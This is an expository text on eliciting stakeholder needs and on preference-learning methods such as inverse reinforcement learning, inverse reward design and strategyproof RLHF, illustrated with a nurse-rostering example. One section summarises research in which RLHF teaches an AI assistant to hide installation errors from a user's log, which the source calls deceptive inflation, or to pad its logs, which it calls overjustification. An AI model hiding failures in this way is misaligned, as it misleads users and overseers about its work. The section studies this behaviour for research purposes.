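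An analyst can fail to understand even what a stakeholder has put into words. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi (2016), in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, add two conditions for understanding. The analyst must be able to give the words some meaning, and that meaning must fit what the analyst already believes about the domain. In one of their interviews, an art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method" of attributing paintings, which the analyst had never heard of. That failure is easy to notice. A wrong meaning that fits the analyst's beliefs is worse because it is harder to notice. If the charge nurse says that a night is "covered", she may mean that somebody experienced is on, while the analyst takes her to mean that both places have names in them.

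Ferrari and colleagues argue that such ambiguities are useful because asking about one often brings out knowledge that the customer would not have volunteered. Asking what "covered" means would bring out the night rule. They base this on 34 simulated interviews, from which they isolated 232 fragments that the analyst found ambiguous. One of the researchers was the analyst in every interview. They present the work as a vision rather than a rigorous empirical study.

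### What people can tell an analyst

In an open interview, the analyst asks a question, lets the stakeholder answer as she likes, and follows up on whatever sounds promising. "Why" questions are especially useful for getting from a requested feature to the need behind it. Suppose the charge nurse asks for a button that locks a name into a shift. When the analyst asks why, she says the trial version moved Priya off Saturday night. When the analyst asks why that mattered, she says it left two nurses on the shift who had both qualified in June. The analyst now knows that the need behind the button is the night rule, and can look for a better way to guarantee it.

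In *Lecture 4*, a set of slides on elicitation, Easterbrook (2004) describes a more systematic version called laddering, in which the analyst uses set types of question to move up and down a hierarchy, such as a tree of goals. Laddering works only for hierarchical knowledge. He also warns that people can give reasons in interviews that they made up after the event.

In *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, the computer scientist Goguen and the linguist Linde (1993) raise a more basic objection to relying on answers. They point out that when researchers ask people how they tie their shoelaces, even people who do it every morning give hopeless descriptions. They learned by watching somebody and have never had to explain it. A sailor may give a much better answer, because sailors have names for knots and their parts. What people can describe therefore depends partly on what those around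 them have had reason to talk about. A charge nurse who trains others to draw up rosters may be able to tell an analyst far more than one who has always done it alone.

People's accounts of how they weave a basket or write a program often differ, in ways that are hard to predict, from what an observer sees them do. Social scientists call this the say-do problem. Goguen and Linde advise against asking people to describe activities they don't normally describe or, if you do ask, "don't believe the answers".

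Questionnaires have a further weakness, because whoever writes one also chooses the possible answers. Goguen and Linde reproduce an exchange from Suchman and Jordan in which an interviewer asks whether the respondent usually thinks of himself or herself as a Republican, a Democrat, an Independent "or what". "As a person," the respondent replies. The interviewer then tries the labels one at a time. The respondent rejects the first two, offers "a Christian", and finally explains that Jehovah's Witnesses look to the government of God's kingdom. This would start an interesting discussion in an ordinary conversation, but the survey's rules forbid one, so the respondent is probably recorded as "Other" or "Don't Know".

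A pairwise comparison in preference learning is a questionnaire with two possible answers. If a charge nurse compares two draft rosters that are unusable for the same reason, she still has to pick one, and her choice doesn't reveal the fault they share. A free-text box would let her report it, but the Bradley–Terry formula can't use her comment.

Analysts can also ask someone to talk aloud while she works, so that she reports her reasoning as it happens instead of reconstructing it later. Easterbrook says these talk-aloud protocols reveal how people struggle with an existing system. Goguen and Linde think the protocols are the one technique that may have no use in requirements work. They examine a famous transcript of a student solving a logic problem, in which he keeps switching between "I", "we" and "you", and at one point says "excuse me". People don't apologise to themselves, so the student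 was talking to an imagined listener and shaping his words to suit. Goguen and Linde also argue that researchers had used such transcripts to support a computer model of human problem solving that turned out to be wrong. This argument is less persuasive, because the model could be wrong even if the transcripts were sound.

Interviewers also affect how much people say. Goguen and Linde describe American studies in which adults showed Black children a toy and asked them to describe it. The children gave a few hesitant words, and the researchers concluded that they lacked language. The linguist William Labov instead left children alone with a rabbit, after telling them it was shy and needed someone to talk to it. The children talked fluently and at length. A nurse who gives an analyst one-word answers may likewise know a great deal but be wary of someone the manager hired.

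### Watching people work

Workplace observation can matter because it does not depend on people describing what they need. Goguen and Linde describe an airline's operations room where some of the staff wanted a space for working together and agreed to an extension that would jut out from a long table. Its angle turned out to make it harder than before for them to look at documents together. The staff knew how to share a document, but they couldn't tell from the plan that the extension would get in the way.

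The most detailed recent evidence comes from DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships. DNV was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use. Its developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and tested the software with the same group every two or three months. For *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues then interviewed six people from the development side and three surveyors. They also spent over 80 hours accompanying seven surveyors at work, crawling through storage tanks and climbing crane towers.

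A few minutes after boarding a ship, one surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive atmospheres, and he found numerous faults. No checklist required him to start there. He attributed the decision to experience and to things he had noticed on the way in, and called it a "gut feeling", but said he couldn't describe the skill to developers. Sporsem and colleagues found that surveyors respond to clues such as how fresh the paint is, how tidy the deck is and how stressed the crew seem.

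Other discoveries had more direct consequences for the software. Surveyors often had to wait, for example while the crew measured the gas in a tank, and could have entered their findings then. But this took so many taps through menus that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. DNV had also added a chat function, partly to record how surveyors solved problems. Surveyors used it for simple questions but telephoned each other about hard ones, so the system never recorded the most valuable conversations. In interviews, the surveyors had given a simplified account of their work and left out most of the interruptions. A screen-sharing test from a quiet office would not have revealed them either.

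The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show that 80 more hours of interviews would have found less. DNV also helped pay for it. However, the developers had already tried the main alternatives, and both they and the surveyors thought the developers needed to go aboard.

Observers may change what people do, and the important event may not happen while they are watching. For this reason, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in their survey of the field, *Requirements Elicitation*, call it serendipitous when observation uncovers things that users know and analysts don't. An analyst could spend a week of nights on the ward and never learn the night rule, because the charge nurse prevents the situation that would reveal it. Sporsem and colleagues reply that observation is mainly a way to understand the conditions under which people will use the system, rather than to collect particular requirements.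 Goguen and Linde, who favour very detailed analysis of recorded conversation and interaction, admit that it takes a great deal of skilled labour and cannot be applied directly to a system that doesn't exist yet. They recommend "zooming", in which analysts start with a general study of the workplace, use interviews or questionnaires to find out which problems matter most to people, and apply the labour-intensive methods only to those.

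### How the techniques compare

Experiments seem to suggest the opposite. Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006), in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Sorting cards, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse. An analyst's experience did not appear to matter. They called the findings preliminary because other researchers had not replicated most of the studies.

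*Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, by Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, adds 13 studies to an earlier review. That review kept 26 of 564 candidate publications, which reported 30 studies of 43 techniques. There were too few studies per technique to pool the results statistically, so the reviewers grouped nearly identical techniques and counted the studies for and against each comparison. The update left interviews in first place, with laddering close behind. Only three of its nine new publications contributed to the results, because the rest were too poor in quality or too unlike the others to combine.

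These findings conflict less with the DNV study than they seem to. *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques* (Dieste and Juristo, 2011), the journal version of the review, draws its guidelines from evidence on interviews, laddering, sorting and talk-aloud protocols. Workplace observation is not among them, so the review does not show that interviews are better than observation. The outcomes it compares, such as the amount and completeness of information, also favour knowledge that people can put into words.

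Later experiments show how much analysts can miss in an interview even when nothing is tacit. In *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness*, Aranda, Dieste and colleagues had 124 people play the analyst in 12 quasi-experiments. Three researchers played the clients, having memorised a list of about 50 concepts, processes and requirements, and answered every question openly. After 30 minutes alone with a client, or an hour in a group, the analysts wrote down what they had learned, which on average covered about 27% of the list. For a battery-recycling plant, which few of them knew anything about, years of experience made no difference. For a text-messaging system, each additional year of interviewing experience was associated with reporting about 4.4 percentage points more of the list, but with only 29 people in that analysis, the result fell just short of statistical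 significance.

The interviews lasted only half an hour, and a real analyst would interview the client again. Still, these analysts could have learned much of what they missed by asking. The researchers also wrote the list before the interviews began, so every item on it was something a client could put into words. This kind of experiment cannot measure how well a technique finds needs that clients cannot put into words, such as the charge nurse's sense of a thin week.

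### Choosing the features

IRL relies on behaviour, so the say-do problem does not affect it directly. The charge nurse never has to describe a thin week, because the algorithm needs only her rosters. It can work through five years of them, which no human observer would do.

It infers only how much she cares about each feature on a list that somebody else has supplied. If the database has no field for seniority and cost is the only feature, the only weight that explains why she keeps paying extra for experienced nurses is one that implies, absurdly, that she enjoys spending money. If the developers rule that out, the best remaining fit is a weight of zero, which makes her choices random. The rosters still contain evidence of what she wants, but the model can represent it only as a liking for spending or as random variation.

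Goguen and Linde give the example of a musicologist who writes down Balinese music in Western notation and will conclude that some notes are too sharp and others too flat, although the notes are correct in Balinese musicians' own theory. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) model makes the same mistake whenever it treats a choice as careless but the person made it for a reason outside the model's list of features.

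Goguen and Linde advise analysts to find "members' categories", the distinctions people themselves use to organise what they do. Their example is a party of eight at a restaurant. An observer could sort the party by employer, sex, eye colour, pregnancy or whether they had just given a paper. Pregnancy mattered when the group decided whether to take a taxi, and employers mattered when people asked for receipts. The waiter put the bill in the middle of the table, facing the only man. Nobody did anything that depended on eye colour. The observer could not have known in advance which categories would matter, and different ones mattered at different moments.

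On the ward, the charge nurse may care whether somebody on the shift has dealt with a cardiac arrest at night, rather than whether somebody is "experienced". Some nurses have dealt with one within three months, while others still haven't after three years. Years since qualification would then predict her choices fairly well, but would fail for nurses like these. An analyst who watched her draw up a roster might hear her mutter that someone "hasn't had a bad night yet" and ask what she meant.

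Developers could instead give the algorithm hundreds of features and let it find the important ones. This helps if the right feature is among them, but it also increases the number of reward functions that fit the same behaviour. With 30 nurses there are 435 possible pairs, and an algorithm given only their names could learn a separate penalty for each pair that the charge nurse avoids. It would predict her past rosters very well, but it would have no penalty for any pair of the six newly qualified nurses who join in September. A neural network can learn its own features from raw data, but the data must contain something that distinguishes newly qualified nurses, and using it must improve the network's predictions of past choices.

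### Categories from pretrained models

Large pretrained models can help find needs that people cannot put into words, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may already contain most of the categories people use. If a developer asked what a nursing roster should take into account, a model trained on nursing textbooks and staffing policies would probably suggest the mix of experience on a shift.

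Some evidence supports this. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) asked models millions of times which of three objects was the odd one out, using 1,854 everyday objects. They could summarise the judgements with 66 dimensions, and the resulting groups of objects resembled those that people form. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested matched people's broad categories but were much worse at capturing finer distinctions, such as how typical each member is of its category. People find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies and may have closed some of that gap.

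The analyst would still have work to do even if a model scored perfectly on such tests. Almost everyone shares the categories of everyday objects, but the respondent in the political survey used categories that the interviewer did not, and "hasn't had a bad night yet" may be used on only one ward. A model might guess what the phrase means, but only if somebody records it first.

The DNV surveyors show another difficulty. A pretrained model may well have learned that neglected paint can be a sign of neglected maintenance. But it can't use that knowledge to explain why a surveyor went straight to the lights unless it has some record of the paint on that ship, and a database of checklists and findings may not have one. Developers can ask a model for possible features and then look for ways to measure them, which is better than inventing the list themselves. They still need evidence from the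 ward to determine which of the many sensible features affect what the charge nurse does.

### A stated reward as evidence

Stakeholders provide evidence through their instructions as well as their behaviour. The ward manager, for example, asked for every shift to be filled at the lowest cost. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) proposes that a system should treat a stated reward function as evidence about the intended one. The designer probably chose a reward that worked well in the situations she had in mind, but it may provide little evidence of what she wants in situations she never considered.

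The standard example is a robot that has to cross various kinds of ground. The designer sets rewards for grass and dirt but forgets about lava, because there is none on the maps she uses for training. When the robot later meets lava, the stated reward gives it no reason to avoid it. The robot should reason that the designer would have written the same reward whether or not she minded lava, and therefore stay uncertain about whether she does.

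In the formula, the probability that a designer writes a given reward depends on how well it would have served her:

P(stated reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, measured by the intended reward, of the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the setting the designer had in mind. The number β, like α in Bayesian IRL, sets how reliably she chooses. The system combines this model of her choices with a prior to find which intended rewards are probable.

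Suppose the manager chose the instruction "lowest cost" over "lowest cost, with an experienced nurse every night" after trying the program in April, when everyone on the ward had at least a year's experience. Both instructions produced the same rosters that month, so she was equally likely to choose the shorter one whether or not she cared about experience. If the probability that she cares was 50% before she chose, it is still 50%. In September new nurses arrive, and the program has to decide whether to roster an experienced nurse on a night when doing so costs 2 extra. If she cares about experience, going without it loses her 5, so the expected loss is 2.5. That is more than 2, so the program should pay for the experienced nurse or ask the manager.

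Suppose instead that she tried the program with September's staff, and "lowest cost" left two newly qualified nurses alone one night. If she cares, the short instruction saves her 2 and loses her 5, so with β = 1 she would choose it only about 5% of the time. If she doesn't care, it saves her 2 and loses her nothing, so she would choose it about 88% of the time. Because she chose it, the probability that she cares falls from 50% to about 5%. The average loss from going without cover is now about 0.25, so the program should save the money. The program should therefore produce opposite rosters from the same instruction, depending on what the manager was looking at when she gave it.

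This method expresses mathematically what a good analyst does by asking what a stakeholder was picturing when she made a request. The program needs that information too. If the developers wrongly assume that she had September's staff in mind, the program will become confident that the night rule doesn't exist. The method also needs data in which September looks different from April. The new nurses stand out if the database records seniority, but if it records so much that everything about September looks new, including the ward's new telephone number, a cautious program may ask about things nobody cares about.

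### The state of the ward as evidence

A system can learn about people's preferences without instructions or a record of past choices, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) gives the example of a robot in a room with an unbroken vase in the middle. People have been walking through the room for some time, and if they hadn't cared about the vase, they would probably have taken the shortest path and knocked it over. The robot can infer that it should go around the vase, although it has never seen anyone do so.

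The method extends maximum entropy IRL, which gives a probability to each complete path. Here the system observes only where the path ended, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

P(present state | reward) = sum of P(history | reward) over every history that ends in the present state

A reward function is more probable if people pursuing it would likely have left the world in the state the system observes.

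On the ward, the present state could include the current month's roster on the office wall. Suppose 8 of the 20 nurses are newly qualified and two nurses work each night. If the charge nurse paired them at random, both would be newly qualified on about 15% of nights, and the chance of 30 nights without such a pair would be less than 1%. If she were simply minimising cost, the chance would be even lower, because those pairs are the cheapest. A roster with no such pair is therefore strong evidence that she has been avoiding them. The program can infer the night rule from this roster alone, without using five years of records or asking any questions.

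This works because people have to make an effort to prevent certain things, and that effort shows in the result. A week of observation could easily miss the night rule because the analyst would be waiting to see an event that the charge nurse always prevents. An analyst who counted the pairs on the wall chart would notice that one kind of pair was missing and could ask about it.

However, somebody has to supply the calculation with the features, a model of how actions change the world, and an estimate of how long people have been acting in it. Shah and colleagues demonstrated the method in simulated environments small enough to add up all the possible histories. A real ward has far too many histories for this, and its present state also has causes other than what the charge nurse wants. For example, if the newly qualified nurses all attend a course on Tuesdays and Thursdays, a few of the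 missing pairs are due to the course and not to the charge nurse's preferences.

The present state also reflects who has had the power to arrange it. Goguen and Linde want analysts to ask whether a new system will reproduce the existing social order or change it. Suppose the newest nurses have worked every Christmas because they were afraid to refuse. The wall chart would look the same if the whole ward had wanted this schedule, so a program that infers preferences from the chart will assign those nurses to work next Christmas too.

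## What happens when people misreport what they want?

The newest nurses on the ward have worked every Christmas because they were afraid to refuse, and they may also tell an analyst that they don't mind. An analyst who believes them will make the same mistake as the program that learned from the wall chart. These nurses know what they want and report something else, unlike a charge nurse who is trying to help but can't describe a thin week.

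People misreport for several reasons. A nurse who wants fewer nights may claim to want none because she expects the manager to split the difference. She may praise the new rostering program because the manager who chose it also writes her appraisal, or because the friendly analyst plainly hopes she will like it. She may tick boxes at random at the end of a twelve-hour shift. She may also approve a roster in good faith after reading a summary that omits the one night when the roster fails. (Sometimes she has no settled preference to report, which is a separate problem.) A remedy for one cause can be no help with another. A bonus for careful answers might stop the random ticking, but it wouldn't help a nurse who fears her manager.

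### What people won't say in front of the manager

By the early 1990s, group workshops had become a popular way to elicit requirements because they promised to speed up the work. Goguen and Linde warned that when a workshop mixes people of very different rank, some of them may keep unpopular opinions to themselves. On the ward, a healthcare assistant who thinks the limit on agency staff is dangerous is unlikely to say so in front of the manager who set it, and the minutes will then record that everyone agreed. Goguen and Linde raised this as a danger that researchers should study, and did not claim to have measured it.

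Milne and Maiden (2012), in *Power and Politics in Requirements Engineering*, add that many stakeholders see a new system as a threat to their power, status or even job. A charge nurse who has drawn up rosters for fifteen years has a reason to make the work sound too complicated for a program. Milne and Maiden also doubt that analysts are neutral. If an analyst reports to management, other stakeholders may assume that she works on management's behalf and choose their words accordingly. People can also use power by controlling who attends a meeting and what is on the agenda. For example, a manager can keep junior nurses from being heard by inviting only senior nurses to the workshop.

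An organisation's official aims can hide its real ones. Goguen and Linde describe two consultants at a large American university who had trouble promoting schemes to help students. The consultants concluded that the administration really cared about "the care and feeding of the faculty" but couldn't say so, because that would contradict the university's mission statement. Goguen and Linde report this only as the consultants' theory, and a tight budget could have produced the same resistance. If the theory was right, more interviews would not have helped, because every administrator had the same reason to repeat the mission statement.

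People also shape their answers to please whoever is asking, even when that person has no power over them. Goguen and Linde raise this as one objection to talk-aloud protocols, and add that a rebellious person may instead try to frustrate the experimenter. An analyst who demonstrates a prototype she has obviously worked hard on is likely to get some praise it doesn't deserve.

People may not be candid even when they are promised anonymity. *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019) reports on research interviews at a large software company, where many employees worried about saying anything negative about the current process even though the researchers had promised not to identify them. Non-disclosure agreements also stopped many of them from answering some questions. Employees would probably be at least as cautious with an analyst who reports directly to their employer.

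### How analysts check what people tell them

The usual remedies are to interview people separately, compare their accounts, and check what they say against documents and observed work. If the manager says that nobody works more than three nights in a row and a junior nurse says in private that it happens every month, the analyst knows that one of them is wrong and can check the payroll to find out which. Agreement between interviews is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten nurses who fear the same manager may all give the same false answer. The payroll is useful because it doesn't depend on what they are willing to say. But documents can also mislead, as the university's mission statement did.

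*Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) similarly advises analysts to confirm information from more than one source where possible, explain how they will use it, and regularly review their understanding with stakeholders. If the whole ward attends the review, though, the healthcare assistant is again being consulted in front of the manager.

There seems to be no study that measures how many false answers these checks catch. The experiments by Aranda and colleagues could not measure this, because their clients answered every question openly. The problem has been known since at least 1992, when Christel and Kang's *Issues in Requirements Elicitation* listed management politics and mistrust among the sources of bad assumptions about a system. Twenty years later, Milne and Maiden still found relatively little research that dealt directly with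 power and politics.

*Trust in Requirements Elicitation* (Burnay and Snoeck, 2017) addressed the question more directly by surveying 35 business analysts and 22 stakeholders on real projects in Belgium. Stakeholders rated how far they would trust an analyst who was, for example, friendly, unkind, expert or inexperienced, on a scale from total mistrust to total trust. They also rated how much trust they would need before discussing topics such as their company's financial strategy. The analysts answered matching questions about stakeholders. The questionnaire measured how candid people expected to be, which may differ from how candid they are. The analysts also chose which stakeholders to invite, so the most distrustful ones may never have received the questionnaire.

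### Making exaggeration pointless

Mechanism design, a branch of economics, looks for collective decision rules under which nobody gains by lying, so that there is no need to detect lies.

Suppose three nurses must all work the same number of night shifts each fortnight, and they want 2, 5 and 6. If the manager averages their requests, the answer is 4.33. The third nurse can raise the average to 5.67, closer to the 6 she wants, by reporting 10. If each nurse may report any number from 0 to 14 and keeps adjusting her report to bring the average closer to what she wants, they end up reporting 0, 1 and 14, for an average of 5. The nurse who wants 5 has to report 1 to offset her colleagues' exaggerations. Anyone who took these reports as what the nurses want would be wrong about all three.

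Now suppose the manager takes the median, the middle number. With honest reports it is 5, and it is still 5 if the third nurse reports 10. She can change it only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from what she wants. The first nurse wants a lower number but can only raise the median, and the middle nurse already has what she wants. So no nurse can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

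This holds only if each nurse has one favourite number and likes the result less the further it is from that number in either direction. Suppose the middle nurse would most like to work no nights, but would rather work six in a row than disrupt her sleep for two. If she honestly reports 0, the median is 2, but she can raise it to 6 by reporting 6, which suits her better, so she has a reason to lie. The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. The median would still be 5 even if the first nurse found more than two nights unbearable and the others hardly cared.

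### Strategyproof RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether RLHF can offer similar protection. In its setting, each annotator picks the better output in each of a fixed set of pairs. She has her own weights on a known list of features, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The developers want the policy that gives the annotators the highest average reward. A dishonest annotator answers throughout as if her weights were different. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a policy she likes better by doing this, whatever the others do.

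Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One of their examples has two annotators and two possible chatbot answers. The first annotator cares only about detail, and the second only about simplicity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for simplicity. With honest labels, the method chooses A, which is worth 0.5 to each annotator. But the first annotator can label as if she disliked simplicity as much as she likes detail. Her false weight of −1 on simplicity cancels the second annotator's +1, so only detail counts and the method chooses B. Her reward rises to 0.75, and the second annotator's falls to 0.

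A single liar can do much more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one recent method, one strategic annotator can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost worthless to the group. She does it by pretending to care about a feature that nobody cares about. If the answer she wants is the only one with a bulleted list, she can label as if lists mattered enormously. The honest annotators express no preference about lists, so nothing offsets her labels.

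However, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives annotators no incentive to misreport, will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the average reward that the best policy would give, where k is the number of annotators. With ten annotators that is a tenth, and collecting more labels does not improve it. The proof treats RLHF as an election and applies a classic theorem about voting rules. A strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter, which ignores everyone else, or always choose between the same two options, which may both be bad.

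Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers all the medians consistent with the data and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. An annotator can still gain by lying because of errors in the estimates, but the limit on her gain shrinks as she labels more pairs. Quadrupling the number of labels halves this limit, as long as they cover every kind of policy that might result.

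The guarantee also requires that developers can adjust each feature independently. They can then use a median to set each one separately, as with the number of night shifts. The ward doesn't meet this condition, because raising the experience level on a shift also raises its cost.

Even where the condition holds, resistance to manipulation requires more data. Leaving out constants and how well the labels cover the best policy, the method's shortfall from the best average reward is at most about:

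√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Here d is the number of features and n is the number of labels from each annotator. The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the average, and it falls as more annotators join. The second term grows with k. If the number of annotators doubles, each must supply four times as many labels to keep that term constant, or eight times as many in total. The extra factor of k remains even when all the annotators want the same thing, so protecting against misreporting weakens the guarantee even for a group without any liars. These are upper limits, and the real loss may be lower. Kleine Buening and colleagues support their method with proofs and do not test it on real annotators.

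### Careless and machine-made labels

Annotators are more likely to lie strategically when they are stakeholders, such as nurses rating a roster they will have to work. A paid annotator with no stake beyond the fee has more reason to save effort than to steer the model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that reward models usually treat each label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. It studies how far annotators meet that assumption and how to motivate them to do so.

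Random clicking does less harm than a consistent bias. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 88% of the time, a difference of two points in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a quarter of the labels are random, the better answer still wins about 79% of comparisons. The fitted difference shrinks to 1.3 points, but the better answer still scores higher. Now suppose people prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, but a quarter of the labels come from a source that always picks the long one. The short answer wins only 45% of comparisons, so the reward model scores the long answer higher, contrary to what people want.

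Real carelessness may not be random either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was biased in particular directions, and that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

Language models are now a likely source of consistent bias, because people can use them to answer questions meant for humans. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in the United States to complete a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least as many times as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. For the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific, a recruitment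 platform designed for academic research, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Nobody on Prolific admitted using AI.

These are only suspected cases, since Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model. The samples were also small, with about 50 people taking each version of the survey. But the flagged answers differed in substance from the others and resembled each other more. When asked how drone operators should handle personal data, 11% of the flagged respondents wanted operators to delete it, compared with about 30% of the other respondents.

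Attempts to stop respondents from using AI had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific respondents not to use it, detected use fell from 8% to zero, although that drop represents only four people. On Mechanical Turk, they tried blocking copy and paste. They estimated that at least 27.5% of respondents may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

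*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers that they believed came from a language model. Nearly two thirds of the 44 treated unusually fast completion as a warning sign. This may be a poor test, because the respondents Xu and Malkin flagged typically took about ten minutes, compared with about six for the others, although that difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

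Neither study looked at annotators who compare outputs for RLHF, so these percentages can't be applied directly to them. Detection could well be harder there, because a click on one of two buttons lacks the stylistic clues that may expose a pasted paragraph. Standard tests of the reward model may not reveal the problem either. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately corrupted preference labels and had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of them to halve the reward signal. That suggests some robustness, but the usual measure of accuracy, how often the model predicts which of two answers people prefer, hardly changed.

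Some developers openly use language models to help produce labels, which can improve the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement rates of 75% for labels from language models alone, 81% for people without such tools, and 87% for the two together. A second set of figures shows the same order, at 63%, 76% and 77%. The combination helped particularly on objective tasks, such as mathematics and programming, where a model with the right tools can check the answer. A language model can only guess which roster a nurse would rather work, and a developer who thinks the guess came from a nurse will trust it too much.

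### Approving what one cannot fully see

An honest, careful annotator can still reward the wrong behaviour if she sees only part of what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. When an installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or send it somewhere the user won't look. If the log shows no error message, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program.

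Suppose the user values a failed installation at −5 and an untouched computer at 0, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation failed when the log shows no error. She then values the clean log at −0.5 and the log with an error at −5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she will prefer the clean log about 99% of the time, although the installation has failed in both cases. Training on her choices teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the user overestimates the assistant by more than she would overestimate the best possible one, and its work looks better to her as a result.

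A suspicious user causes a different problem. In Lang and colleagues' second example, a successful installation normally produces no message, and the user assumes silence means the assistant skipped the job. She dislikes reading long logs but prefers one that proves the work was done, so the assistant learns to produce them. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an assistant does worse work to avoid being underestimated.

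Lang and colleagues prove that if what happens fully determines what the user sees, and standard RLHF chooses a policy that is not truly best over one that is, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This holds even if the assistant intends nothing, because training reinforces whatever the user approves. They cite two studies from 2024 as detailed experimental evidence that deceptive behaviour can emerge when evaluators have limited time or see only part of the work.

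One remedy is to account for what the user could see and what she believed about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated user in four cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the method found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the user's choices did not reveal enough to determine what she wanted. Developers would also have to know what each real user believes about events she didn't see, which may be as hard to find out as what she wants.

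### Guarantees and motives

Analysts can question a suspect answer, but they can't be sure of getting the truth. Mechanism design can guarantee that nobody gains by misreporting, but only under narrow assumptions, including one about motive. Suppose the ward adopts the median rule and the manager reads every form. The nurse who wants 5 nights believes that the manager favours people who volunteer, so she writes 7. The median of 2, 7 and 6 is 6, one more night than she wanted. The guarantee holds if the nurses care only about how many nights they work, but she also cares about how her form looks to the manager.

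An analyst might remember that this nurse swapped out of two night shifts last month and ask her in private why she now wants seven. She may tell the truth or give another cautious answer. Asking can also reveal information that no rule for combining numbers would find. If the third nurse explains that she asked for 10 nights because she needs the extra pay, the ward might offer her better-paid weekend shifts instead. Under the median rule, she would have honestly reported 6, and nobody would have had a reason to ask why.

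Developers can also detect suspect answers, as Xu and Malkin did using records of copying and pasting. But those records don't show whether a respondent used a chatbot to tidy her grammar or never read the question, and the survey had no analyst to follow up.

The ward could combine the approaches by collecting the numbers on anonymous forms, taking the median, and having the analyst talk to each nurse separately. Anonymity would give the nurses less reason to try to impress the manager, although with only three nurses, the manager could probably guess who wrote what.

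None of this would help the user with the clean log, who has no reason to lie and doesn't know that anything is wrong. An analyst would check the computer itself, much as she would check an interview against the payroll. Lang and colleagues mention a similar option for RLHF, mixing many cheap evaluations based on partial information with some expensive ones in which the evaluator sees everything.

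## What if a person's wants are inconsistent, or form only when asked?

An honest nurse who can see everything the program has done may still give inconsistent answers. She may choose one roster on Monday and the other on Thursday, or have no preference until someone shows her both and asks. Neither a private interview nor a median rule will fix this, because both protect a preference she already holds. Requirements engineers and machine-learning researchers both encounter this problem when they use pairwise comparisons, but they treat the contradictions differently.

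### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

Most projects have more requirements than the budget allows, so somebody has to decide which to leave out. On one project at the telecoms company Ericsson, the team sorted requirements into three priority classes, built the top class, and dropped or postponed the rest. In *A Cost–Value Approach for Prioritizing Requirements*, Karlsson and Ryan (1997) replaced this with the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), Thomas Saaty's general method for making decisions.

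In AHP, a stakeholder compares each pair of requirements and rates how much more valuable the better one is, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely so). If A scores 3 against B, B scores 1/3 against A. The analyst puts the ratings in a square table, divides each entry by its column's total, and averages each row to get the priorities.

Suppose the ward manager rates three draft rosters in this way. She says that A is three times as good as B, B is three times as good as C, and A is five times as good as C. The calculation gives A 63% of the total value, B 26% and C 11%. Her ratings don't quite agree, because three times three is nine, not five. AHP measures the disagreement with a consistency index (CI) and a consistency ratio (CR):

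CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1)

CR = CI/RI

n is the number of items. To find λ, the analyst multiplies the table by the priorities, divides each result by the matching priority, and averages the quotients. λ equals n if all the ratings agree and is larger otherwise. RI is the average consistency index of tables filled with random ratings, which is 0.58 for three items. The manager's λ is about 3.04, so her ratio is about 0.03. This is below the usual limit of 0.10, so her rating of five counts as ordinary imprecision.

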